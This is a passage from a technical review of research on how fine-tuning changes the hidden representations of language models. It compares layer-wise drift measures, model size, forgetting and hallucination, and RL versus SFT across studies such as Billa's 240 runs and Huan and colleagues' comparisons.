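A score can also mislead researchers about which layers matter most to the effect of fine-tuning. They often plot change by layer and assume that the layer with the most change matters most. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues tested this assumption in GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on sentiment classification, question answering and English–French translation, with two datasets per task.

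They measured change in three ways. For each attention head, they compared the attention weights before and after training using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. They also converted each layer's hidden states directly into predictions to see how well the layer could already do the task, and they computed CKA layer by layer.

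For causal importance they used edge attribution patching. This method treats the model as a graph in which attention heads and feed-forward parts pass their outputs to later parts along edges. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the score is

$$S_{u\to v}=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L}(x)\cdot\big(a_v(x)-a_v(x')\big)\big]\Big|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one, $a_v$ is the activation at $v$, and $x'$ is a corrupted input, such as a review with its emotional words masked. The score estimates how much the lead would shrink if the edge carried the corrupted signal. Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and checked them by swapping in the corrupted signals. Performance fell by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random edges.

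The important edges were concentrated in a few layers, while the change in attention was spread more evenly. The layers where attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges. CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers in every model. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of internal change is only weakly related to causal importance.

Part of this mismatch is expected. A change in layer 5 carries through to every layer above it and can alter their attention. The change measured by CKA would then peak near the output even if the decisive change was much lower. Edge attribution also finds what the fine-tuned model uses for the task, and much of that may have been in place before fine-tuning. The study is good evidence against reading a peak in a change profile as the location of a new behaviour, but it doesn't show that the large changes had no effect.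 Testing that would require undoing the changes layer by layer and checking how the behaviour responds.

Li and colleagues ran one related intervention. They found the components that were important for two different tasks, froze them, and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one of the tasks. Identifying and freezing these components helped to prevent forgetting. In all nine combinations they tried, with Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, performance on the other task was 2 to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning.

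They also report that smaller models changed more. The average KL divergence in attention was about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B. They suggest that larger models already have richer features and need less adjustment. The difference may also reflect the fact that the two models come from different generations of Llama and were trained differently. For translation, the 7B model went through the data once in batches of 8, and the 1B model three times in batches of 32. KL divergence also has no upper limit, so the average can be dominated by a few tokens that the original model attended to and the fine-tuned model gives almost no weight. Raju's model pairs, measured by RSA and CKA, showed no such decline with size.

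## Controlled fine-tuning experiments across model sizes

Released models differ in training data and recipe as well as size, so researchers can't isolate the effect of size by comparing them and have to do the fine-tuning themselves. The early experiments of this kind used BERT, mostly to find out which layers changed.

Merchant and colleagues found that how far down the network the changes reached depended on the task. After BERT learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its second-to-last layer still had an RSA similarity of 0.84 with the original. Reading-comprehension training changed the model mainly above layer 7, and training on grammatical parsing changed it from layer 4 or 5 upwards. They suspected that the changes were concentrated near the output partly because gradients can shrink as they travel back through the network.

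Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning moved representations farther in the upper layers than in the lower ones but preserved much of their arrangement. They fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech and projected the movement of each label's centroid onto two principal components. The movements ranged from about −3 to 3 in layer 2 and from −12 to 13 in layer 12. Even in the upper layers, the distances between labels before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5.

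Zhou and Srikumar also compared five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 110 million parameters. On a task that sorts questions into 50 types, they counted the clusters needed to separate the labels. Fine-tuning reduced the count from 399 to 51 in the smallest model and from 162 to 51 in the largest, so it reorganised the smallest model more. But the smallest model trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) and the largest for three, because the small models learned too slowly.

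The amount of training can change the conclusions. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2022) tested whether a simple classifier on BERT's top layer could tell if a sentence contained two swapped words. Its accuracy was 83% before fine-tuning, 78% after BERT was fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs of questions, and 54%, barely above chance, after fine-tuning on the full set of 364,000 pairs. When Mehrafarin and colleagues repeated the smaller sets so that each model received the same number of updates, the differences shrank to less than 3 points. The number of updates therefore mattered much more than the variety of the data. Merchant and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning preserves most linguistic information depends on the length of training and the kind of information tested.

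### 240 runs on 15 models

Billa's study covers far more models. Its main experiment used nine models with 110 to 350 million parameters: seven transformers and two non-transformers, Mamba and RWKV. A reduced version used six larger models from the OPT and Pythia families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

All the training text came from Wikipedia. The models that read from left to right had four tasks:

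- ordinary next-word prediction;
- span denoising, which means filling in missing stretches of text;
- SimCSE and Barlow Twins, two contrastive tasks that train a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence and to keep different sentences or features distinct.

BERT and its relatives had similar tasks, with masked words in place of next words.

Billa trained each of 38 model-task combinations in five standard ways, for a total of 190 runs. One reduced the learning rate by 5% with each layer down from the top, one used the same rate for every layer, one used LoRA, one froze the normalisation parameters, and one froze the bottom half of the layers. Another 20 runs tested the equal-step control described below, 16 repeated earlier runs with new random seeds, and 14 used the larger models.

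For every run, Billa used the 290 prompts and seven relative depths mentioned earlier. Before computing the Procrustes distance, Billa centred both tables and scaled them to a size of 1, so the distance can range from 0 to about 1.41. Neither this distance nor CKA detects a uniform shift of the hidden states, however large.

The fitted slope was positive in 189 of the 190 standard runs, so layers closer to the output tended to change more. The exception was one run of CodeGen-350M with a slope of −0.03. Two of the training methods favour this result, since one freezes the bottom half of the layers and the other uses a lower learning rate for lower layers. But the slopes were also positive when every layer had the same learning rate.

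The slope can be positive even when the distance rises and then falls across the layers. When Pythia-160M was trained on SimCSE, its Procrustes distance was 0.13 at a relative depth of 0.10, about 1.2 in the middle of the network and 0.57 at the end. The slope was still 0.418, mainly because the lowest layers had hardly changed.

### The equal-step control

Upper layers might change more simply because they receive larger updates. Billa tested this with the rescaling of updates mentioned earlier, which works as follows:

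1. Put each layer's weights in a separate group, and all other weights, such as the token vectors, in one more. A 12-layer model has 13 groups.
2. Save a copy of the weights $W$ and let the optimiser take its normal step, $\Delta W$.
3. For each group, calculate the length of the weights, $\|W\|$, and of the update, $\|\Delta W\|$.
4. Rescale the update to one thousandth of the length of the weights:
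$$W_{\text{new}} = W + 0.001\,\frac{\|W\|}{\|\Delta W\|}\,\Delta W$$
5. Continue with the next batch and repeat.

This keeps the direction of each group's update and changes only its length. The slope should disappear if larger updates near the output fully explain it.

It disappeared in some models and not in others. The table gives the slope under standard training, followed by the slope under the control.

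| Model | Next-word prediction | Span denoising | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.187 → 0.385 | 0.332 → −0.233 | 0.304 → 0.348 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.438 → 0.595 | 0.849 → −0.006 | 0.648 → 0.384 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.179 → 0.018 | 0.418 → −0.106 | 0.283 → −0.236 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.314 → 0.162 | 0.397 → −0.146 | 0.278 → −0.159 |

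BERT-base, the fifth model in this test, kept a clearly positive slope on all four tasks Billa tried.

Billa links the pattern to layer design. In OPT, GPT-2 and BERT, the feed-forward part of a layer reads the hidden state after attention has added its output (a sequential design). In Pythia and CodeGen, attention and the feed-forward part read the same hidden state, and the layer adds their outputs together (a parallel design). The sequential models mostly kept their slopes, while the parallel ones lost some or all of theirs. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the comparison covers only five models, which also differ in training data and tokenizer.

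Billa explains the contrastive tasks separately, arguing that they produce almost no gradient in the lower layers of left-to-right models. The control enlarges these tiny updates to full size, so the lower layers change a lot in directions that are mostly noise.

Pythia-160M's slope of zero on next-word prediction also needs careful interpretation, because the Procrustes distance rose and then fell with depth, and the two changes cancelled in the straight-line fit. The distance was 0.37 at the lowest depth, 0.96 at depth 0.40 and 0.48 at the greatest depth.

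The control also changed the amount of movement as well as its distribution over layers. Billa chose the factor of 0.001 to match the total change under standard training, but the match was poor for next-word prediction. The average distance over the seven depths rose from 0.14 to 0.71 in Pythia-160M and from 0.07 to 0.18 in OPT-125M. Over the 15,625 steps of a run, the weights in each group travelled a path about 15 times their own length, although steps in different directions partly cancelled. Some of the differences between standard and equal-step slopes may therefore come from much heavier training.

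### The reversal at 1.3 billion parameters

Billa repeated the control on next-word prediction in OPT-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B, with the same number of steps and effective batch size. OPT's slope fell from 0.296 in the small model to 0.099 in the large one, while Pythia's rose from 0.000 to 0.265. Pythia now had the steeper slope, so the contrast between layer designs seen in the small models did not hold at the larger size. Depth alone can't explain why the slopes moved in opposite directions, because both families went from 12 to 24 layers.

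The evidence for the reversal is one run per model at two sizes. Under standard training, three seeds of Pythia-160M gave slopes within about 0.01 of each other, much less than the change of 0.265, but Billa did not repeat the equal-step runs with other seeds. As explained earlier, the control may also act more strongly on a wider model. The result is still a clear reason not to assume that large models will behave like small ones of the same design.

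### Stable slopes from 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Standard training gave much steadier results across sizes:

| Model size (OPT / Pythia) | OPT, next word | Pythia, next word | OPT, SimCSE | Pythia, SimCSE | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M / 160M | 0.208 | 0.131 | 0.332 | 0.418 | all weights, batches of 32 |
| 1.3B / 1.4B | 0.219 | 0.174 | 0.216 | 0.323 | all weights, batches of 8 |
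| 2.7B / 2.8B | 0.179 | 0.150 | 0.247 | 0.361 | LoRA |
| 6.7B / 6.9B | 0.197 | 0.147 | 0.262 | 0.382 | LoRA |

On next-word prediction, OPT's slopes stayed between 0.179 and 0.219 while the number of parameters grew 53-fold. A slope describes where the change falls, not how much there is, so these similar slopes don't show that fine-tuning changes large and small models equally. For example, fitting a line to Billa's LoRA figures for Pythia-160M gives a slope of 0.132, almost the same as the 0.131 from full training, but the average distance with LoRA was 0.07, half the 0.14 from full training.

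The last depth also strongly influences the slope. A model with no change at the first six depths and a distance of 0.3 at the last would have a slope of 0.19. OPT-125M is fairly close to this, with distances of 0.075 at a relative depth of 0.90 and 0.278 at 1.00. OPT's slopes may be steady across model sizes mainly because its final hidden states changed by similar amounts at every size.

The training recipe also varied with size. Billa used LoRA for the models of 2.7 billion parameters and above because of memory limits. The models of 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters were trained with smaller batches, so they received about four times as many updates per epoch, and Mehrafarin and colleagues' results suggest that the number of updates matters a great deal. Among the LoRA runs alone, OPT's slope rises slightly with size, from 0.157 at 125 million parameters to 0.179 and 0.197, while Pythia's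 goes from 0.132 to 0.150 and 0.147. Neither trend is strong enough to support a conclusion from single runs.

The training task had a much larger effect than model size. In BERT-base, average slopes ranged from 0.22 for span denoising to 1.09 for judging whether one sentence follows another in a text. Billa could partly predict these differences before training by computing the gradient of each task's loss at the final hidden states and measuring how much it differed from the pretraining task's gradient. In eight of the nine main models, tasks whose gradients differed more tended to have steeper slopes.

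None of the tasks involved instruction tuning or RL, the kinds of training that turn a language model into an assistant. Huan and colleagues compared SFT with RL on Qwen3-14B, but they tested only one model size, so their comparison can't show an effect of size.

### BERT-base and BERT-large

The closest Billa's data come to isolating size is a comparison between BERT-base (110 million parameters) and BERT-large (340 million). Both trained on the same text for three epochs, with the same learning rate and batch size. BERT-large has twice as many layers and is a third wider. Averaging the Procrustes distances over the seven depths gives a simple measure of the amount of change. These are the averages for runs with the same learning rate in every layer:

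| Training task | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Masked words | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Span denoising | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| SimCSE | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Next sentence | 0.79 | 0.38 |

BERT-large changed more than BERT-base on three tasks, equally on one and half as much on another. Two of the increases, of 36% and 42%, came mostly from the top of the network. After training on masked words, for example, the distance at the final layer was 0.34 in BERT-base and 0.58 in BERT-large. Part of the increase may come from the fixed learning rate, which can move a wider model's hidden states farther per step.

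The next-sentence result probably has a different cause. BERT already had an output layer for this task from pretraining. In BERT-base, that layer answered "next sentence" for 88% of Billa's inputs when only half were, so fine-tuning had a large error to correct. Billa suggests that the pretrained output layer behaves differently in BERT-large, which would account for the smaller change. In these runs, the effect of size depended on the task, so the conclusion from a single task would have depended on which one was tested.

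### When Procrustes distance and CKA disagree

Billa found that Procrustes and CKA slopes had the same sign in all 226 main runs. The measures agreed much less on the amount of change. After OPT-125M trained on span denoising under the equal-step control, they gave these values:

| Relative depth | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.153 | 0.260 | 0.336 | 0.395 | 0.473 |
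| 1 − CKA | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.130 |

At a relative depth of 0.90, the Procrustes distance was 28% of its maximum, but CKA changed by only 0.4%. The measures' different scales don't explain this gap, because in BERT-base a similar Procrustes distance of 0.41 went with a CKA change of 0.134, more than 30 times as large.

A single dominant direction, perhaps due to massive activations, could produce this disagreement. If one direction holds 92% of the variance and stays the same, while training completely reorganises the other 8%, spread over a few directions, the Procrustes distance would be about 0.4. CKA would change by less than 0.01, because it weights directions by the square of their variance. If this explanation is right, OPT's lower layers changed considerably in ways that CKA could not detect.

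The disagreement between CKA and Procrustes distance affects one of Billa's main conclusions. By CKA, nearly all the change in GPT-2 and OPT is in the final layer, compared with about half in Pythia and a similar share in CodeGen. Billa attributes this difference to architecture. For standard next-word training, the Procrustes distances in the same tables put the final layer's share at 62% for GPT-2, 56% for OPT, 28% for Pythia and 25% for CodeGen. The families still differ by this measure, but more than a third of the change in GPT-2 and OPT is outside the final layer.

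The jump at the end may also have a technical cause. Widely used software for running these models returns the last hidden state after a final normalisation step, but returns the earlier ones without it. If Billa recorded that last state, normalisation could have reduced the dominant direction and allowed CKA to detect other changes.

### Whether the most changed layers matter most

Freezing experiments gave some support to the change profiles in BERT. Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers and trained the rest. On sentence inference, where fine-tuning had made shallow changes, accuracy stayed nearly the same unless they also froze the last two layers. On parsing, where the changes went deeper, performance began to fall with fewer layers frozen.

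However, the layers that changed most were not reliably the best ones to train. Billa placed LoRA only in those layers and compared this with placing it in randomly chosen layers. In Mamba, the most-changed layers did better in five of six comparisons. In BERT, they did worse at predicting masked words, with a final loss of 2.44 against 2.31 for random layers. Spreading the same number of trainable parameters over all layers gave a loss of 2.26 and was the best choice in most cases.

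In larger chat models, the layers where fine-tuning matters most seem to be in the middle of the network. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets each. They then restored a few neighbouring layers at a time to their earlier weights and measured how much the loss increased. The same layers tended to matter on every dataset, with average rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.87 between datasets.

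These were also the layers where, before any fine-tuning, the hidden states changed most from one layer to the next. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, that happened between layers 8 and 14 of 32. The relationship held in all five chat models but was weak or absent in the base version of LLaMA-2-7B.

Liu and colleagues describe these as the layers that fine-tuning modifies most, which seems to contradict Billa. But their experiment measures how much the loss depends on a layer's new weights, not how far its hidden states moved. If a layer adds little to the hidden state, restoring its old weights may raise the loss only slightly, even if training changed them substantially. Billa's distances also include changes carried up from the layers below. Like Li and colleagues' CKA profiles, they can therefore peak in the final layers even if the most important changes are in the middle.

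### Drift and hallucination

Two experiments from 2026 connect drift, the movement in hidden states, to what a model can still do. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied questions that a model answers correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards. They trained their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

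Self-distillation prevented most of the loss. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and kept a frozen copy. They then trained the model on both known and new facts, with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from the copy's. Accuracy fell by only 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before.

To look for the cause, they taught the model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", made from parts of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. They measured drift as the average cosine distance between layer 14 hidden states before and after training. These hidden states came from the last token of each name in facts the model already knew but did not see during training.

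In every run, drift reached about 5% in the first epoch, while the model was learning the question format. Ordinary SFT on realistic names then raised it to about 11%. Drift stayed near 5% when the model learned random identifiers or learned realistic names with self-distillation. Accuracy also fell more after SFT on realistic names (about 10 points) than after SFT on random identifiers (2 points). With a penalty on weight movement, accuracy still fell by about 10 points.

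This is more informative than a drift score alone because the random identifiers serve as a harmless reference. They require the same format and the same number of new facts, so the extra 6 points of drift probably come from similarity between new and old names. Kaplan and colleagues also varied that similarity by replacing parts of the invented names with random characters. In the four versions, the average cosine between invented and real names before training was 0.45, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.71, and the resulting losses were 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, respectively.

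The measurement also used the states of names whose facts the model might forget, the ones most likely to matter. That may be why drift tracked forgetting better here than general measures did in other experiments. But the comparison uses only three drift curves from one layer, and it doesn't prove that the drift caused the forgetting.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the forgetting with a simple model of memory in which similar names interfere with one another. The probability of losing a fact is a decreasing function of

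$$\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}$$

where $m$ is the original lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ is the width and $S$ is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old name and all the new ones. With everything else equal, a model four times as wide would suffer half the interference. In practice, $m$ and $S$ could change with size too, and the authors intend the formula to predict rankings rather than exact amounts. They found the same qualitative trends in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which supports the general explanation but not this specific dependence on width.

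### The best reward model was not the least changed

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether limiting drift in a model's hidden states helps it apply its training to new data. They studied reward models, which score responses so that developers can train assistants to give better ones. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model judged pairs of responses, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned from its judgements. To limit drift, they penalised the squared distance between the larger model's final-layer hidden states and those of a frozen copy of the original model, divided by the width of the hidden states.

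The student trained on a dataset called HelpSteer3. The table gives its accuracy at choosing the preferred response, on this dataset and on two it had not seen:

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| With a penalty weight of 0.0001 | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |

The penalty generally kept the hidden states closer to the original, as measured by CKA and by canonical correlation analysis, a relative of PWCCA. A penalty weight of 0.01 kept the model closest to the original but gave worse accuracy than 0.0001, so accuracy was highest at an intermediate amount of drift. The best weight, 0.0001, was the smallest of the three tested, so an even weaker penalty might have done better.

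Le and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the frozen hidden states, because similarity to the original doesn't show whether useful information survived. With the penalty, these classifiers were 4.1 points more accurate on HelpSteer3, 4.9 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.9 on UltraFeedback.

The penalty did not help with every model and dataset. When Qwen3-8B was trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised accuracy on UltraFeedback from 67.6% to 72.1% but lowered it on Anthropic Helpful from 59.4% to 56.8%. Choosing the checkpoint with the least drift would have given a worse reward model in the Llama experiment, and in the Qwen experiment, how much to limit drift depended on which new dataset the model was evaluated on.

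## Comparisons of released models with their base versions

Few research groups can afford to fine-tune a model with 32 billion parameters several times, so most evidence about models that large comes from released ones. Huan and colleagues measured PCA shift in 15 fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, nearly all of them released by other developers. They conclude that going from 7 to 32 billion parameters substantially reduces the shift, which is the most direct claim about size in any of these studies. The decreases they measured are large, but they are weak evidence for an effect of size.

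### The fall from 7 to 32 billion parameters

Huan and colleagues used three kinds of benchmark questions: mathematics, other reasoning (code, planning, science and medicine), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation. The claim about size is based on two SFT recipes, S1.1 and OpenThinker2, which their developers applied to both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. S1.1 uses 1,000 worked solutions, and OpenThinker2 uses about a million.

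| Model | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1.1-7B | 9.8 | 15.5 | 205.7 |
| S1.1-32B | 2.4 | 1.8 | 7.5 |
| *Fall* | *4-fold* | *9-fold* | *27-fold* |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 388.8 | 444.0 | 5,486.2 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 25.4 | 72.0 | 726.8 |
| *Fall* | *15-fold* | *6-fold* | *8-fold* |

The shift was smaller at 32B than at 7B in all six comparisons, but all six involve the same two starting models. PCA shift is in raw units, so if the 32B starting model has smaller hidden-state values along its first two components, every shift in it would be smaller. Depth may also contribute a little. If shifts at different layers cancel as they would with random signs, going from 28 layers in the 7B model to 64 in the 32B model would lower the score by about a third.

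Units can't fully explain the smaller shift, though, because they would shrink it by the same factor for both recipes on the same prompts. The maths shift fell 4-fold for one recipe and 15-fold for the other, and on non-reasoning tasks the order was reversed. This irregularity also counts against larger models being more stable by a fixed factor. Developers often change the learning rate and other settings with model size, which could account for part of the pattern.

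The fine-tuning recipe mattered more than model size. S1.1-7B and OpenThinker2-7B started from the same model, but their shifts on maths differ 40-fold. LIMO-32B, another SFT model, shifted by 15.7 on maths, more than the smaller S1.1-7B did.

In the SimpleRL series, which applies RL to Qwen2.5 base models, the maths shift rises with size:

| Parameters | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
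|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 7 billion | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 14 billion | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

This isn't good evidence that larger models change more, either, because the models have different widths (1,536, 3,584 and 5,120). If the movement per coordinate were the same in all three, a shift of 0.5 in the smallest model would correspond to shifts of about 0.8 and 0.9 in the others. The 14B figures are also somewhat doubtful, because Huan and colleagues list the same three numbers again for a model based on Qwen3-14B.

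*Improving Latent Reasoning in LLMs via Soft Concept Mixing* (Wang, Duan and Du, 2025) uses the same kind of distance to measure shifts after RL with LoRA. Ordinary RL shifted a 1.5B model by 0.04 and an 8B model by 0.02 on maths, and shifted both by 0.05 on commonsense questions. With the paper's own variant of RL, the 8B model shifted more than the 1.5B model on maths (0.09 against 0.05) but less on commonsense questions (0.04 against 0.09). These results show no trend with size, because the direction of the difference varies and the two models come from different families.

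### Shift and lost abilities

Huan and colleagues interpret a small shift as a sign that a model has kept its general abilities. As a check, the next table lists the shift on non-reasoning tasks alongside the average score on their four non-reasoning benchmarks before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Training | Shift | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1.1-7B | SFT | 205.7 | 56.8 | 31.4 |
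| OpenThinker2-7B | SFT | 5,486.2 | 56.8 | 25.5 |
| S1.1-32B | SFT | 7.5 | 60.3 | 43.3 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | SFT | 726.8 | 60.3 | 38.3 |
| LIMO-32B | SFT | 7.5 | 60.3 | 57.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL | 1.1 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

The larger models lost less. The 7B S1.1 model lost 25 points and the 32B one lost 17, while the OpenThinker2 models lost 31 and 22. This gives some behavioural support to the idea that size protects general abilities, but the effect of size is far weaker in the losses than in the shifts. From 7B to 32B, S1.1's shift fell 27-fold, while its loss fell by a third.

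Among models of the same size, the shift poorly predicts how many points a model loses. S1.1-32B and LIMO-32B started from the same model and shifted equally far, but S1.1 lost 17 points and LIMO only 3. DAPO-Qwen-32B has the smallest shift in the table and still lost 14 points. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, dropped from 83.8 to 59.8.

Huan and colleagues summarise behaviour with a transferability index. For each benchmark they divide the gain by the original score, average these relative gains within a group of tasks, and divide the result by the average for maths. An index above zero means training on maths also helped elsewhere. The index can be misleading when the original scores are close to zero. The 1.5B SimpleRL model has an index of +104.5 on non-reasoning tasks, mainly because its scores on two benchmarks rose from 0.3 to 1.3 and from 1.1 to 2.1. Its scores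 on the other two fell slightly.

### RL and SFT on the same problems

The survey's second main claim is that RL changes representations less than SFT. Among the 15 models, the maths shift was 0.3 to 2.9 after RL and 2.4 to 409.9 after SFT. But the two groups mostly had different starting points. The Qwen2.5 models trained with RL started from base models, whereas S1.1, LIMO and OpenThinker started from chat models.

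General-Reasoner allows a closer comparison of SFT and RL, because both versions started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were trained on questions from the same set. SFT shifted the hidden states by 7.9 on maths and 118.2 on non-reasoning tasks. RL still shifted them less, by 2.9 on maths and 64.8 on non-reasoning tasks, but the difference is only two- to threefold.

Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment in which they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 maths problems in three ways. One run used RL, with rewards for correct answers. The other two used SFT on solutions that the larger Qwen3-32B had written, keeping only those that reached the correct answer. One SFT run used solutions with long written reasoning, and the other used solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its reasoning mode off.

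| Model | Maths shift | Non-reasoning shift | Maths score | Non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| RL | 8.5 | 36.9 | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| SFT with reasoning | 19.2 | 38.2 | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT without reasoning | 21.4 | 113.7 | 32.3 | 29.0 |

On maths prompts, RL moved the hidden states less than half as far as either SFT run did, even though it improved the maths score most. However, its learning rate was 50 times lower (0.000001 versus 0.00005). RL made at least four times as many updates, which partly offsets this difference, and low learning rates are normal in RL. The experiment fairly compares two typical recipes, but it can't show whether the smaller shift came from the RL objective or the lower learning rate.

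On non-reasoning tasks, RL and SFT with reasoning produced almost the same shift, but the RL model scored 53.2 and the SFT model 21.1. A larger shift also didn't mean a lower score between the two SFT models, since the one that shifted three times as far scored higher. The released chat version of Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, shifted farther than any of these models (129.8) and averaged about 70.

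The models' written answers suggest why PCA shift missed so much. Huan and colleagues asked the models to repeat a request for a resignation email before writing the email. The RL model did so. The SFT model began reasoning about the instructions, produced more than 3,000 repetitive tokens and never finished the email. This behavior can greatly lower a model's score on simple tasks, but PCA shift may barely reflect it, because the shift is calculated from hidden states over the questions and the problem starts once the model is writing.

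The difference between the RL and SFT models was clearer in their outputs. The KL divergence from the base model on IFEval was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT without reasoning. On a set of maths problems, it was 0.084 after RL and 0.372 after SFT. Huan and colleagues also checked how far down the base model ranked the tokens that each fine-tuned model wrote. The average change in rank was 0.98 for the RL model and 10.6 for the same SFT model.

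### Does RL itself limit the change?

Several papers have since tested whether RL preserves a model better than SFT, and whether the objective is the reason. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT changed the weights much more than RL in every layer. It adds that the result might reverse if RL made the larger updates.

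*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that lowering the learning rate for SFT reduced forgetting but left SFT short of its target score, even with more passes through the data. RL reached its target with no noticeable forgetting, and this difference held across model families and sizes.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute this. They lowered the batch size along with the learning rate, so that the model took more but smaller steps. When they trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model to use software tools, this setting lowered its score on the new task by 1.0 point but raised its score on earlier abilities by 9.3 points. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on a test of general knowledge, the case in *Retaining by Doing* where SFT had caused the most forgetting. With a different setting, SFT matched RL's score with essentially no forgetting. Their main findings also held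 in a 14B model.

Most of these experiments compare SFT with self-distillation, which trains a model on its own outputs but isn't RL. Self-distillation kept some advantage, gaining 26.7 points on bar-exam questions and losing 5.4 on earlier abilities, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates. So training on a model's own outputs probably helps, but much of the forgetting attributed to SFT seems to come from aggressive training settings.

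Shenfeld and colleagues provide further evidence that the training algorithm alone doesn't determine how much a network forgets. Their small image network forgot less with SFT than with RL when they chose the SFT labels to stay as close as possible to the network's original outputs. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting.

Joshi and colleagues' results also help explain the weak link between shift and benchmark scores. Most of the forgetting they saw was on tasks where the model has to write something, such as code or a response to a harmful request, while scores on multiple-choice tests were fairly stable. They also looked for a warning sign in the weights, but three measures of how far the weights had moved showed no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. It is not known whether a hidden-state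 measure would have given a warning.

The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT using Huan and colleagues' maths data and learning rates. RL improved both models at maths, but on many other tasks the two models changed in opposite directions. SFT made Gemma worse on every task outside maths, whereas it improved Qwen on some, and the SFT-trained Qwen beat the RL models on a set of graduate-level science questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the SFT solutions suited Qwen better because a larger Qwen model had written them. They measured only behaviour, so their study doesn't test whether the difference in PCA shift also depends on the starting model.

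Two smaller studies from 2026 did look inside models. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) identified 297 attention heads, or 51.6% of the total, that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct uses to answer chemistry questions. After SFT, the same method found about 265 heads, including 52% of the original 297. After SFT followed by RL, it found 296, including 68% of the original 297.

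These percentages need to be compared with chance. A random choice of 265 heads would include 46% of the original ones, and a random choice of 296 would include 51%. The overlap is only 6 points above chance after SFT and 17 points above it after RL. It is still higher after RL, but both figures are low, and repeating the search on the unchanged model would show how much of the difference is noise. Because RL started from the SFT model, the experiment shows only what RL adds to SFT.

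*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a counterexample to the idea that RL leaves hidden states nearly unchanged. It uses 400 questions to compare Qwen3-0.6B with a released version trained with RL on school-level maths problems. At the last layer, the average cosine distance between the two models' hidden states was 0.511. A classifier retrained on the RL-trained model's states could still separate reasoning questions from factual ones almost perfectly, so that information remained despite the large change in geometry. This is weak evidence about RL in general, since it comes from one small model that Nabi did not train. If that model started from a different version of Qwen3-0.6B than the one it was compared with, the distance would include the difference between versions.

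RL appears to move hidden states less than SFT when developers run both in the usual way. No study here has shown that this difference remains when both methods learn the new task equally well and SFT uses settings chosen to limit forgetting.

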